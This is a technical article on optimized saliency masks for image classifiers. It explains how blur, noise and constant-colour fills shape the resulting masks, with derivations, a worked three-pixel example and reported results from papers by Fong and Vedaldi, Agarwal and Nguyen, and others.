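# Blur, noise and constant fills in optimized saliency masks, and the problem of unnatural inputs

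## What an optimized mask is, and why removed pixels need a replacement

An optimized saliency mask marks the part of an image that most affects the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. To find the mask, an algorithm alters some pixels, runs the classifier on the altered picture, measures the change in the output, and adjusts the selection until a small region accounts for most of the effect. People use these masks to find out whether a classifier relies on an object or on its surroundings. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow, so a classifier could label them all correctly by detecting the snow, without using the bear.

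Fong and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), and researchers still build on it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to several newer vision models. Every version has to replace the altered pixels with something, and the choice of replacement influences which region the algorithm marks. The usual choices are a blurred copy of the picture, random noise and a flat colour. Papers call the replacement a baseline, a reference, an infill or simply a fill.

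### Class scores and saliency maps

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that takes the whole grid and returns one number for each class on its list. Most classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2013 competition version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The number for a class c is the class score, and it comes in two forms. The raw score S_c is what the network's last layer puts out. The softmax probability P_c rescales the raw scores so that they are all positive and add up to 1:

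P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The sum runs over every class k, so the probability of "robin" can fall because the robin score fell or because the score for an unrelated class rose. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the raw score for this reason. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) minimized the softmax probability, while Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, used the raw score, so the two papers optimize their masks for slightly different quantities.

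A saliency map shows which pixels in a picture mattered for a score. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. This takes a single backward pass through the network, but it covers only tiny changes. As Trędowicz and colleagues point out, a small change to a pixel may move the score a great deal even though the rest of the picture also carries the same information.

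The alternative is to make large changes and observe their effect on the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Their square has a fixed shape and covers one place at a time. If either of two birds in a photograph is enough for the label "robin", covering them one at a time may barely change the score, and neither bird will look important. An optimized mask can cover both at once because it can take any shape and have several separate parts.

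### Why a pixel cannot be absent

Large changes, unlike tiny ones, raise the question of what it means to remove a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes most models as functions of all their inputs, so removing one input requires a convention for what the model receives in its place. For images, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the design of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the pixel grid and need a number at every position.

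Setting the pixel to zero does not solve this, because zero is also a value. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a zero means the patient is in mortal danger, not that the reading is missing. Black pixels can also be meaningful, since most of a killer whale is black. Anyone who picks a fill is therefore defining absence, knowingly or not, because the baseline "encodes what counts as the 'absence' of a feature" (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

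The one exception is the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a list of tokens. Jain and colleagues show that one can drop a patch from the list without replacing it. Mask optimization methods generally don't do this. Trędowicz and colleagues ran many of their experiments on vision transformers and still fill the unselected pixels. One likely reason is that a patch is either in the list or out of it, while mask optimization fades pixels in and out gradually. A method that fills pixels also runs unchanged on convolutional networks.

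### The deletion and preservation objectives

A mask m assigns each pixel u a value m(u) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it fully with the fill, and values in between mix the two or apply a weaker blur. Some papers reverse this convention. The perturbation operator Φ combines the picture x, the mask and the fill into the masked image Φ(x; m), which is the classifier's only input.

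Fong and Vedaldi set up two searches. The deletion objective looks for the smallest region whose replacement makes the class score fall. With f_c for the class score and x for the original picture, it reads:

minimize over m:  λ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The sum measures how much of the picture the mask replaces. The constant λ is the penalty per pixel, so replacing one more pixel is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by more than λ. Without that penalty, the search could replace the entire picture.

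The preservation objective looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the fill covers everything else:

minimize over m:  λ · Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x; m))

Now the price falls on what the mask keeps, and the minus sign rewards a high score.

Gradient descent solves both. The algorithm starts from an initial mask, builds the masked image, runs the classifier, and computes how the expression would change if each mask value went up or down a little. It then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 steps with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. They started from a disc in the centre of the picture, just large enough to cause 99 per cent of the drop in score that blurring the whole picture would cause. The fill affects every step because each new masked image contains it. The search is local, so it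 finds a good mask near the starting point, which may not be the best one.

The two objectives can give very different regions for the same photograph. Dabkowski and Gal call these the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region, and use a picture of seals as an example. Part of one seal's face is sufficient for the label "seal", but the mask has to cover far more to destroy the label, because any seal left in view would support it. They want a mask to meet both objectives, so they combine them into one.

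A weakness of the original formulas is λ, the weight on mask area. Fong and colleagues object that class score and mask area are not measured on a common scale, so different values of λ give different masks with no clear way to compare them. Their version fixes the area in advance, for instance at 5 or 10 per cent of the picture, and finds the mask of that size with the highest score. Repeating this for several sizes shows the smallest area that keeps the score above a chosen threshold. Trędowicz and colleagues broaden what the mask can preserve to either a class probability or the network's internal representation of the whole image, by penalizing the squared difference between the outputs for the masked and original images.

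### Keeping the search away from artifacts

The formulas above reward any mask that changes the score, and a neural network's score can change sharply in response to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. A mask with one free value for each pixel can produce such a pattern. The result is an artifact, a mask that changes the score by creating unusual structure rather than by removing the object's features. Artifacts reveal something about how the network behaves, as Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge, but they do not show where the evidence for "robin" lies. The 2017 paper adds three safeguards against them, which later work has kept or adapted.

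The smoothness penalty, known as total variation, increases with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is much larger for fine swirls and speckles than for a single blob with a soft edge.

Fong and Vedaldi optimize a low-resolution mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it eightfold with some blurring. The search therefore controls only 784 values for a picture of about 50,000 pixels, and the resulting mask cannot contain detail at the scale of single pixels.

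Random jitter shifts the picture and the mask relative to each other by a few pixels at each step. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the picture loses its effect, so the search has to find a region that works on average over the shifts.

With the penalty and the jitter in place, the deletion objective becomes:

minimize over m:  λ₁ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ_u |∇m(u)|^β + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x shifted by τ; m)) ]

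Here ∇m(u) is the local slope of the mask, β sets how heavily steep slopes count, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask much further by replacing the grid with one closed curve described by a few coefficients, because masks with many free values can still satisfy the objective without marking anything meaningful. The curve favors rounded, compact regions and fits long, thin objects badly.

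### Three fills, and two kinds of unwanted evidence

Suppose a mask covers only the bird in a photograph of a robin on a branch. A blur fill turns the robin into a brown and orange smudge while the branch stays sharp. A constant fill replaces the bird with a patch of a single colour, often the average colour, and a noise fill replaces it with something like television static. Fong and Vedaldi wanted deletion to resemble something that could plausibly happen to a photograph, and they chose these three fills as stand-ins because they had no access to the process that generates images. An inpainter, a generative model that fills the gap with plausible content based on the surroundings, comes closer to that aim but has its own difficulties.

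Surviving evidence is information about the class that remains in a region after filling. The smudge on the branch has plenty of it, since it is still robin-coloured and about the size of a robin. Covert and colleagues' definition of a removed feature suggests checking whether the masked image changes when the covered pixels in the original are altered. It doesn't change if the fill is a fixed colour, but it does if the fill is blur, because each blurred pixel is an average of original ones. Dabkowski and Gal add that blur does little to scenes made of broad, smooth shapes, such as seashores and mountains. Trędowicz and colleagues mix their blur with a heavily distorted copy of the same picture because colour and texture cues stay visible under blur alone.

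A fill can also introduce evidence, which is information for or against some class that comes from the fill or its edges. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a green patch may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals often seen on grass, such as giraffes. If the objective uses the softmax probability, a green patch anywhere in the robin photograph could lower the robin's probability just by raising the giraffe's. A deletion mask might then cover a spot that has little to do with the bird. Surviving evidence should instead make a preservation mask too small, because the blurred surroundings help keep the score high.

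### Inputs unlike the training data

A masked image may also be out-of-distribution, or off-manifold, as a whole, meaning that the process behind the training data would almost never produce it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that inputs with replaced features are generally out-of-distribution because they contain values that did not occur in training. They worry that training never determined what the output for such an input should be. They imagine a model that learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and an explanation that replaces the word with a placeholder symbol absent from the training data. The output for the placeholder then depends largely on the model's random starting weights and the settings its designer chose, and so does every explanation that uses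 it.

Unnaturalness is a separate problem from introduced evidence. A skilled retoucher could replace the robin with a cluster of blossom, which would add new evidence but leave an ordinary photograph. Static in the robin's place would suggest no particular class to a human eye, but hardly any photograph in ImageNet looks like that.

Anyone who chooses a fill, or judges a mask made with one, therefore has to ask how the fill changes the mask, and whether the masked image is so unnatural that the mask reflects the classifier's reaction to a strange input rather than its behaviour on ordinary photographs. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) similarly require a fill to remove information without pushing the image too far out of distribution. Fong and Vedaldi were concerned about strange inputs from the start. They wanted to explain how a network normally operates,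 and they described artifacts as belonging to a set of images that it would then have a negligible probability of meeting.

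## Writing the fill as a formula and seeing how it steers the mask

The fill affects the search for a mask only through the perturbation operator Φ, so once Φ is written out, we can calculate how a given fill steers the mask at each pixel. The formulas also show that papers use "blur" and "noise" for operations that behave quite differently, which matters when reimplementing a method or comparing masks from two methods.

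### The operators of 2017

Fong and Vedaldi printed one line for each of their three fills. With x(u) for the original value of pixel u, the lines are:

constant:  Φ(x; m)(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ₀

noise:  Φ(x; m)(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · η(u)

blur, as printed:  Φ(x; m)(u) = ∫ g_s(v − u) · x(v) dv,  with s = σ₀ · m(u)

Here μ₀ is an average colour and η(u) is a separate Gaussian random number for each pixel. The function g_s is a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation s, the blur width, so the integral averages the surrounding pixels, giving nearby ones the most weight. The maximum width is σ₀, which Fong and Vedaldi set to 10 pixels.

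The constant and noise lines keep a pixel when m(u) = 1, but the blur line blurs it most there, with width σ₀, and leaves it sharp when m(u) = 0, where the width is zero. This is almost certainly an error, because it makes the objectives trivial. The deletion objective adds a penalty of λ for each unit of 1 − m(u), so a mask of all ones would blur the whole picture with no penalty. The preservation objective penalizes m(u), so a mask of all zeros would leave the picture intact with no penalty. In the 2019 paper, Fong and colleagues wrote the width as σ_max · (1 − m(u)), which agrees with the other two lines and is the version to implement.

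The constant and noise lines have the same shape. With r(u) for the value of the fill at pixel u, both are cases of a blend:

Φ(x; m)(u) = m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · r(u)

Any image can serve as r. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which hides whole visual concepts to explain a classifier, first computes a filled version of the entire picture as r, then copies pixels from it into the region of the original to be hidden. Its fills include a blurred copy, solid white, an average colour, noise, and blurred noise. Its masks are binary and use the opposite convention, with 1 for the pixels to hide.

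### Two operations that both go by the name of blur

A "blur fill" can be a blend with one fixed blurred copy of the picture or a blur whose width changes from pixel to pixel. The 2017 and 2019 formulas describe the variable width, but much of the later work uses the blend, sometimes citing the 2017 paper for it. In *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, Kang, Jung and Lee (2019) searched for regions whose removal raises a class score and wrote Fong and Vedaldi's operator as a blend with a single copy blurred with width 5. Karimzadeh and colleagues also blend with one blurred copy.

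Blending with a blurred picture and varying the blur width give the same image if every mask value is exactly 0 or 1 and the maximum width is the same. They differ at intermediate values, which the search has to pass through. At m = 0.5, a blend averages the sharp and blurred pictures, while a variable-width blur uses half the maximum width. If the picture contains stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the maximum width is 10, and the mask is 0.5 everywhere, the blend leaves half of the stripes' contrast and the variable-width blur leaves less than 1 per cent. A classifier that relies on fine texture therefore loses its evidence almost at once under a variable-width blur, but gradually under a blend.

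Calculating a different Gaussian average at every pixel would be slow, so Fong and colleagues approximate it with a stack of images. They blur the whole picture at evenly spaced widths from zero to σ_max, and the mask value at each pixel determines a position in the stack. A position between two levels gives a weighted mixture of them. The released implementation, Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, defaults to eight levels and a maximum width of 20 pixels, so the widths are 0, 2.9, 5.7, 8.6, 11.4, 14.3, 17.1 and 20 pixels. A mask value of 0.95 then gives 65 per cent of the original pixel plus 35 per cent of the same pixel blurred at width 2.9.

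The stack can also hold progressively darker copies, which the 2019 paper calls fade-to-black. A pixel x(u) with mask value m(u) becomes m(u) · x(u), which is a blend with a fill of zero. Whether zero looks black depends on how the picture was prepared. The code multiplies the prepared values, so if an earlier step subtracted the average training colour, as is common, the picture fades to that colour.

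Trędowicz and colleagues blend three images instead of two, adding a blurred copy to the original and the distorted copy. At each pixel, the original's share is m(u), the distorted copy's share is the smaller of 1 − m(u) and a learned number α, and the blurred copy makes up the rest. The search starts with m = 0.25 everywhere and α = 0.25, so the first image the classifier receives is a quarter original, a quarter distorted and half blurred. The value of α usually shrinks along with the mask during the search. On a small vision transformer with class probability as the target, it averaged 0.017 over ten pictures. At that value a fully replaced pixel is about 98 per cent blurred copy, so the distorted copy mainly affects the image early in the search. The method draws a new distortion and a new blur width between 15 and 25 pixels at every step.

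### Replacing a pixel with noise, or adding noise to it

Fong and Vedaldi describe their noise fill as "injecting noise", which sounds like addition, but their formula replaces the pixel. At m(u) = 0 nothing of the original value is left. Adding noise would mean:

Φ(x; m)(u) = x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · η(u)

Adding noise to the original value keeps that value present at every setting of the mask and only makes it harder to read. SmoothGrad, a technique for cleaning up gradient saliency maps, adds noise in this way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it by averaging the gradient over 20 copies of the input, each with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. This is meant to average out fluctuations in the gradient while preserving the content of the picture.

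The same standard deviation therefore has different effects in different papers. In an additive method it controls how much of the picture remains legible, whereas a replacement method removes the original value at any setting, so the standard deviation only controls how rough the noise looks.

### How the fill enters the gradient of a blend

What steers the search is the derivative of the class score with respect to m(u). The formula below is a derivation from the blend formula using the chain rule, and does not come from the papers in this general form. If m(u) rises by a small amount δ, colour channel k of the pixel moves by δ · (x_k(u) − r_k(u)), away from the fill and towards the original. Multiplying by the classifier's sensitivity to that channel and adding up the three channels gives:

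D(u) = ∂f_c/∂m(u) = Σ_k G_k(u) · (x_k(u) − r_k(u))

G_k(u) is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k of pixel u, evaluated at the current masked image. The derivation assumes that r does not change with the mask, which is true for a flat colour, a given draw of noise or a fixed blurred copy.

Fong and Vedaldi consider a black fill at an untouched picture, where D(u) is the gradient times the pixel value. They use this case to show a flaw in the plain gradient as a saliency map. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its plain gradient is the list of weights. That list is the same for every picture, while the product of weight and pixel value depends on the picture.

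The fill influences D(u) in two ways. The difference x − r depends only on the fill's definition of absence, and it sets how far and in which direction the pixel can move. The gradient G depends on the fill because the masked image already contains it. If the classifier responds erratically to unnatural images, that response affects the search through G. Because x − r also depends on the fill, a mask can change with the fill even when the classifier handles every masked image sensibly.

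With the area penalty added, the search lowers m(u) under the deletion objective when D(u) is greater than λ, and raises m(u) under the preservation objective in the same case. Both objectives therefore mark a pixel if the difference between its original value and the fill adds more than λ to the score. For a linear classifier, D(u) is constant during the search, so both objectives mark the same pixels. The smallest destroying and smallest sufficient regions therefore differ because of nonlinearity, as when a network needs only one of two seals.

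If a pixel equals the fill in all three channels, then D(u) = 0 whatever the classifier does. Since λ is positive, the search can never select that pixel. For example, it can't select asphalt that matches a grey fill or a cat that matches a black one. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the picture, also multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) note in *Attribution in Scale and Space* that a black baseline suppresses dark features in this method even when they seem important.

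This is strictly true only for masks with one free value per pixel. In the 28 × 28 masks of 2017, each value controls a patch of pixels, and its gradient is a weighted sum of D(u) over the patch. A pixel that matches the fill can therefore enter the marked region along with its neighbours. In the method of Karimzadeh and colleagues, the mask changes mainly near its boundary curve, so the pixels there determine nearly all of its changes.

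The difference x − r also helps explain why Fong and Vedaldi found that constant and noise fills produce artifacts more easily than blur. In a clear sky, the blurred copy is almost identical to the original, so no mask can create visible shapes there. With a constant fill in a contrasting colour, a mask can create them anywhere in the sky. In one of their examples, with a constant fill on GoogLeNet, the optimized mask left a pole untouched and lowered the score by adding sharp shapes to the sky beside it.

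**Other classes.** With the softmax probability as f_c, and D_k(u) for the same quantity computed from the raw score of class k, the chain rule gives:

∂P_c/∂m(u) = P_c · (D_c(u) − Σ_k P_k · D_k(u))

The sum can be enough to select a pixel even if D_c(u) is zero. Kang and colleagues found that their masks differed between runs and suspected that this dependence on the other classes was the cause. The masks became consistent when they added a penalty that kept either the other classes' raw scores or the target's own raw score near the original values. They were searching for pixels that lower a class score, so their result is only indirect evidence for this explanation in ordinary saliency masks.

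### A worked example with three pixels

A linear classifier shows the effect of the fill alone. Suppose a row of three grey pixels has values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the classifier's weights are 4, 1 and −1. The score is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.7. Completely replacing one pixel with the fill lowers the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between its value and the fill's.

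With a black fill, the differences equal the pixel values, so the drops are 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2. The last drop is negative because brightness in the third pixel lowers the class score, so blackening it raises the score. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, the first pixel does not change, and the drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.3.

A small blur can represent the third kind of fill. It replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, which gives 0.7, 0.53 and 0.55. The drops in score are then −0.8, about 0.37 and 0.35. Blurring the first pixel raises the score because the average brings in brightness from the second.

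| Fill | Drop, pixel 1 | Drop, pixel 2 | Drop, pixel 3 | Pixels marked at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Grey 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 and 3 |
| Neighbourhood average | −0.8 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 2 and 3 |

The first pixel has by far the largest weight. It is the most important pixel under a black fill, irrelevant under a grey fill, and appears to be evidence against the class under the average fill. The third pixel shows the opposite pattern between black and grey, because its darkness contributes nothing relative to black but supports the class relative to mid-grey.

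None of the three rankings is a mistake. A linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, natural or not, so it cannot react strangely to a masked image. The rankings differ only because the fills define absence differently, and a more natural-looking fill would not change that. Each mask shows which pixels matter compared with a particular fill, so a caption that omits the fill is incomplete. Trędowicz and colleagues similarly say that their masks are sufficient only together with the composite used in the search.

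The example also suggests checking, before any optimization, how much the score drops when the fill replaces the whole picture. Filling all three pixels with black lowers the score by 2.7 and filling them with grey lowers it by 0.7, but filling them with the average raises it by about 0.08. Fong and Vedaldi's rule for sizing the starting disc would fail here because blurring the whole picture causes no drop, and a deletion mask made with this fill would have little drop in score to explain.

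### When noise and grey are the same fill

For a linear classifier, replacement noise with a mean of 0.5 has the same effect on average as a flat grey of 0.5. Under the blend formula, blending in the noise gives, on average, the image blended with grey. The score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so its average over many draws of the noise is the score of that average image. In the three-pixel example, the average drops with noise are again 0, 0.4 and 0.3.

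Any difference between grey and noise that remains after averaging over many draws must therefore come from the classifier's nonlinearity, and real networks are highly nonlinear. For example, a unit that computes the squared difference between two neighbouring pixels is a crude detector of rough texture. Its output on flat grey is zero. On independent noise with the same average brightness and a standard deviation of 0.2, its average output is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so the noise adds evidence of texture that the grey fill did not contain.

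A single draw of noise can also mislead, even with a linear classifier. Replacing the first pixel by noise of standard deviation 0.2 changes the score by 0 on average, but the change has a standard deviation of 0.8 because the weight is 4. If the algorithm draws the noise once and keeps it for the whole search, then at λ = 0.25 it marks the first pixel whenever the draw is below about 0.44, which happens in about 38 per cent of cases. Drawing fresh noise at every step moves the search towards the grey result. Fong and Vedaldi's formula does not specify whether to keep or redraw the noise, so a paper that uses a noise fill should state which method it used.

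If additive noise has a mean of zero, its average effect on a linear classifier is zero at every pixel, so on average the classifier's output doesn't help the search choose which pixels to mask.

### The gradient of a variable-width blur

The blend formula for D(u) does not apply when the mask controls the width of the blur. The replacement for it, again a derivation and not a published result of the mask papers, starts from a standard fact about Gaussian blur. Let L(u, σ) be the picture blurred at width σ. As Xu and colleagues point out, blurring obeys the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads through a plate. They write it with a scale parameter equal to 2σ². In terms of σ itself it becomes:

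∂L/∂σ = σ · ∇²L

The symbol ∇² stands for the Laplacian, which measures how far a pixel lies below or above the average of its immediate surroundings. It is zero on a flat surface and on an even ramp, and large at edges and small spots. Since the width at pixel u is σ(u) = σ_max · (1 − m(u)), raising m(u) lowers the width at the rate σ_max, and the chain rule gives:

∂f_c/∂m(u) = −σ_max · σ(u) · Σ_k G_k(u) · ∇²L_k(u, σ(u))

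The blur width σ(u) is zero at an untouched pixel, so the whole expression is zero there, however important the pixel is. The effect is stronger on a pixel grid than the formula suggests. With a maximum width of 20, a mask value of 0.99 gives a blur width of 0.2 pixels, and a neighbouring pixel then gets about four millionths of the weight of the central one. The picture hardly changes, so the classifier's output gives no useful direction for adjusting the mask.

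A deletion search that starts from a mask of all ones would therefore never move, because the score provides no gradient and the area penalty pushes every value back towards 1. A preservation search from the same start would move, because its penalty favours smaller masks, but at first it would lower the values without guidance from the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi avoid a complete standstill by starting from a disc whose pixels already have some blur. But with an exact variable-width blur, the disc could grow only at its soft edge.

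Interpolating between the levels of a stack removes most of the problem. With eight levels there are seven gaps, and for mask values just below 1 the pixel is a mixture of the untouched picture and the copy with width 2.9. The gradient in that range is:

∂f_c/∂m(u) = 7 · Σ_k G_k(u) · (x_k(u) − L_k(u, 2.9))

This is again the gradient of a blend, with a mildly blurred copy as the fill, and it does not shrink as m(u) approaches 1. The exact formula concentrates the change at the far end of the gap and leaves the near end flat, whereas the mixture spreads the same total change evenly. Fong and colleagues say they use the stack for efficiency, but it also lets them start from a mask that preserves everything.

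The one exception in the code that Facebook released is a mask value of exactly 1, where there is no next level, so the code uses the top level twice and the gradient is zero. In practice the search does not start there, because the code smooths the mask. It takes a soft maximum over nearby values after scaling down the more distant ones, so even parameters that all equal 1 produce mask values slightly below 1. A version without this smoothing that started from a mask of exact ones would get no signal from the classifier on the first step.

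Xu and colleagues also favour blur because widening a Gaussian blur over a whole picture never creates new bright or dark spots, so they argue that it can only destroy features. Moving a picture towards a noise baseline can create such spots, and they attribute spurious marks in a saliency map for a starfish to this. Their argument applies only partly to masks, because it requires the same blur width everywhere and a mask breaks that condition. Suppose a row of pixels has values 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and only the third is replaced with the average of the five pixels centred on it. That average includes the first white pixel, so the third pixel becomes 0.2 while the pixels on both sides of it stay black, which creates a new faint spot. A wider blur can bring in light from further away.

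## Setting the width of the blur

A picture that looks badly blurred to a person may still contain plenty that a classifier can use. Fong and Vedaldi justified their blur width of 10 pixels by its appearance, saying it "yields a significantly blurred image". A short calculation shows what a given width removes, and running the classifier on the blurred picture shows whether it can still use what remains.

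### What a given width removes

Mathematically, a picture is a sum of striped patterns, some fine and some broad. A Gaussian blur leaves each pattern in place and lowers its contrast. If a pattern has frequency f, meaning that it repeats every 1/f pixels, a blur of width σ keeps this share of its amplitude:

share kept = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The table applies the formula to a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers.

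| Pattern repeats every | σ = 5 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 pixels | 82% | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 pixels | 95% | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 224 pixels | 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

A width of 10 therefore removes the texture of feathers, fur and bark but leaves the rough outline of a large bird, its main colours and the division between sky and ground. This is why Dabkowski and Gal warn about seashores and mountains. A seashore is mostly a few wide bands of colour, and a band pattern that spans the whole picture keeps 96 per cent of its contrast. The average colour has a frequency of zero, so a blur of any width preserves it.

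For a single round spot of radius R on a plain background, the same calculation gives the contrast left at the spot's centre as 1 − exp(−R²/(2σ²)). At σ = 10, an eye 10 pixels across keeps 12 per cent of its contrast, a head 40 pixels across keeps 86 per cent, and a body 100 pixels across keeps nearly all of it. The same blur can therefore nearly erase a distant bird but leave a close-up easy to recognize.

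Only the ratio of the blur width σ to the size of the pattern matters, so σ has to grow in proportion to the resolution of the picture. A σ of 10 pixels in a 224-pixel picture corresponds to about 17 in a 384-pixel picture and about 3 in a 64-pixel picture.

### What classifiers still recognize after blurring

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested the standard width, σ = 10, on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They blurred the whole of each picture in a set of 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The probability of the correct class still averaged 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. An average can hide large differences between pictures, so the effect of the blur still needs to be checked on each picture.

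In a second test, they used a segmentation network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then filled only the bird. A different convolutional network, Inception-v3, classified the filled pictures. The table also gives two measures of how much each filled picture resembles the original. MS-SSIM compares image structure and equals 1 for identical pictures, while LPIPS is a distance based on a neural network's features and equals 0 for identical pictures.

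| Fill in place of the bird | Accuracy | MS-SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original picture) | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 | 2.423 |
| Grey | 13.3% | 0.731 | 3.186 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% | 0.707 | 3.208 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 | 3.639 |

Blur leaves the most behind on all three measures. The accuracy column, though, does not rank the fills by how cleanly they remove the bird. Noise has the lowest accuracy, yet in Agarwal and Nguyen's example the bird's shape remains visible under blur, grey and noise, and only the inpainter hides it. The noise may have lowered accuracy by adding evidence for other classes, or by making the picture so odd that the network's output means little.

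Accuracy is also a coarse measure because it counts only the top answer. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, and telling them apart often takes fine plumage detail. If the network mistakes a blurred robin for another small bird, the picture counts as a failure even though much of the evidence for a bird, and some of the evidence for a robin, remains. The class score would show this remaining evidence.

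The remaining accuracy also doesn't have to come from the object. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) masked out the boxes that ImageNet provides around its labelled objects and tested models on the background alone. Four convolutional networks scored 16 to 20 per cent and four vision transformers 28 to 34 per cent on normalized top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. Some of the 26.4 per cent for blurred birds therefore probably comes from branches, water and sky. The gap of 17.5 percentage points between blur and inpainting is a better estimate of what the blurred bird contributed, though still a rough one, since an inpainter can also add evidence.

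### How too narrow a blur distorts the mask

Suppose the classifier gives a robin photograph a probability of 0.90 for "robin", and blurring the whole picture lowers this only to 0.60. A deletion search with this blur cannot bring the score near zero just by removing evidence of the robin. What it does instead depends on its stopping rule. With a penalty on area, it may stop early with a faint or patchy mask. Artifacts also become a greater risk, because they may be the easiest way left to lower the score.

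If the search has to reach a fixed target, a weak blur makes the mask spread. Agarwal and Nguyen built a variant of the 2017 method that starts from the untouched picture and keeps adding blurred pixels until the class probability falls to the level of a random guess. They report that blur masks can cover the entire picture when the class survives a complete blur. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier relies on the whole scene, when the mask is actually that large because the blur is too weak to hide the class.

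A preservation mask has the opposite problem. An empty one produces the fully blurred picture, so in this example the search starts with a score of 0.60. If the aim is 0.80, sharpening the eye and beak might be enough. They would be sufficient for "robin" only alongside the robin-coloured shape in the blurred remainder, but the small mask would make them look sufficient on their own. When the method fixes the mask's area in advance, the mask cannot shrink, but the smallest area that reaches the threshold is too small for the same reason.

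In both cases the mask can only locate evidence that the blur removes. The search responds to the difference between each pixel and its fill, which here is only the fine detail. If a classifier recognizes robins mainly by an orange patch 100 pixels wide, a blur of width 10 leaves most of that patch in every masked image, so marking the patch does not help the search, which may mark the beak instead.

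### The starting disc and the normalized score

The fully blurred picture also determines where the 2017 search begins. In the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, Fong and Vedaldi report trying random starting masks, masks with every value set to 0, 0.5 or 1, and the central disc, which worked best. They tried radii from 0 to 175 pixels in steps of 5 to find the smallest disc that produced the 99 per cent drop in a normalized score. For preservation, they looked for a disc that kept at least 99 per cent of that score. If no radius worked, they started with the whole picture blurred. They also softened the disc's edge to avoid triggering artifacts.

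In symbols, with x_blur for the fully blurred picture, their description amounts to:

normalized score = (f_c(Φ(x; m)) − f_c(x_blur)) / (f_c(x) − f_c(x_blur))

This sets the fully blurred picture to 0 and the original to 1, regardless of the probability the classifier gives the blurred one. In the robin example, a disc passes the 99 per cent test once the probability falls to 0.603, when "robin" is still the most likely label. A normalized score near zero shows that the mask lowers the probability about as much as blurring the whole picture does, but evidence for the label may remain. Reporting only normalized scores can therefore hide the fact that a blur barely works. The measure also becomes unstable when the two reference scores are close together. If the blurred picture scores 0.88, a drop of 0.02 in the probability moves the normalized score from 1 to 0.

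Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, object to the disc for another reason. ImageNet photographs tend to have their object in the middle, so a central disc gives the search a strong advantage that it may not have on other datasets. They tested random starts instead. For an ordinary ResNet-50, masks from different random seeds had an average structural similarity of 0.72, where 1 means identical. When comparing two blur widths, part of any difference between the masks may therefore come from the start. Using the disc does not remove this problem, because a wider blur changes the score of the fully blurred picture and so can change the disc's size.

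### How masks change with the width

Bansal and colleagues also varied the blur width, making masks with the 2017 method at widths of 5, 10 and 30 pixels for 1,735 ImageNet pictures. They used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each. The robust versions had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the same classification when someone alters the pixels slightly to cause an error.

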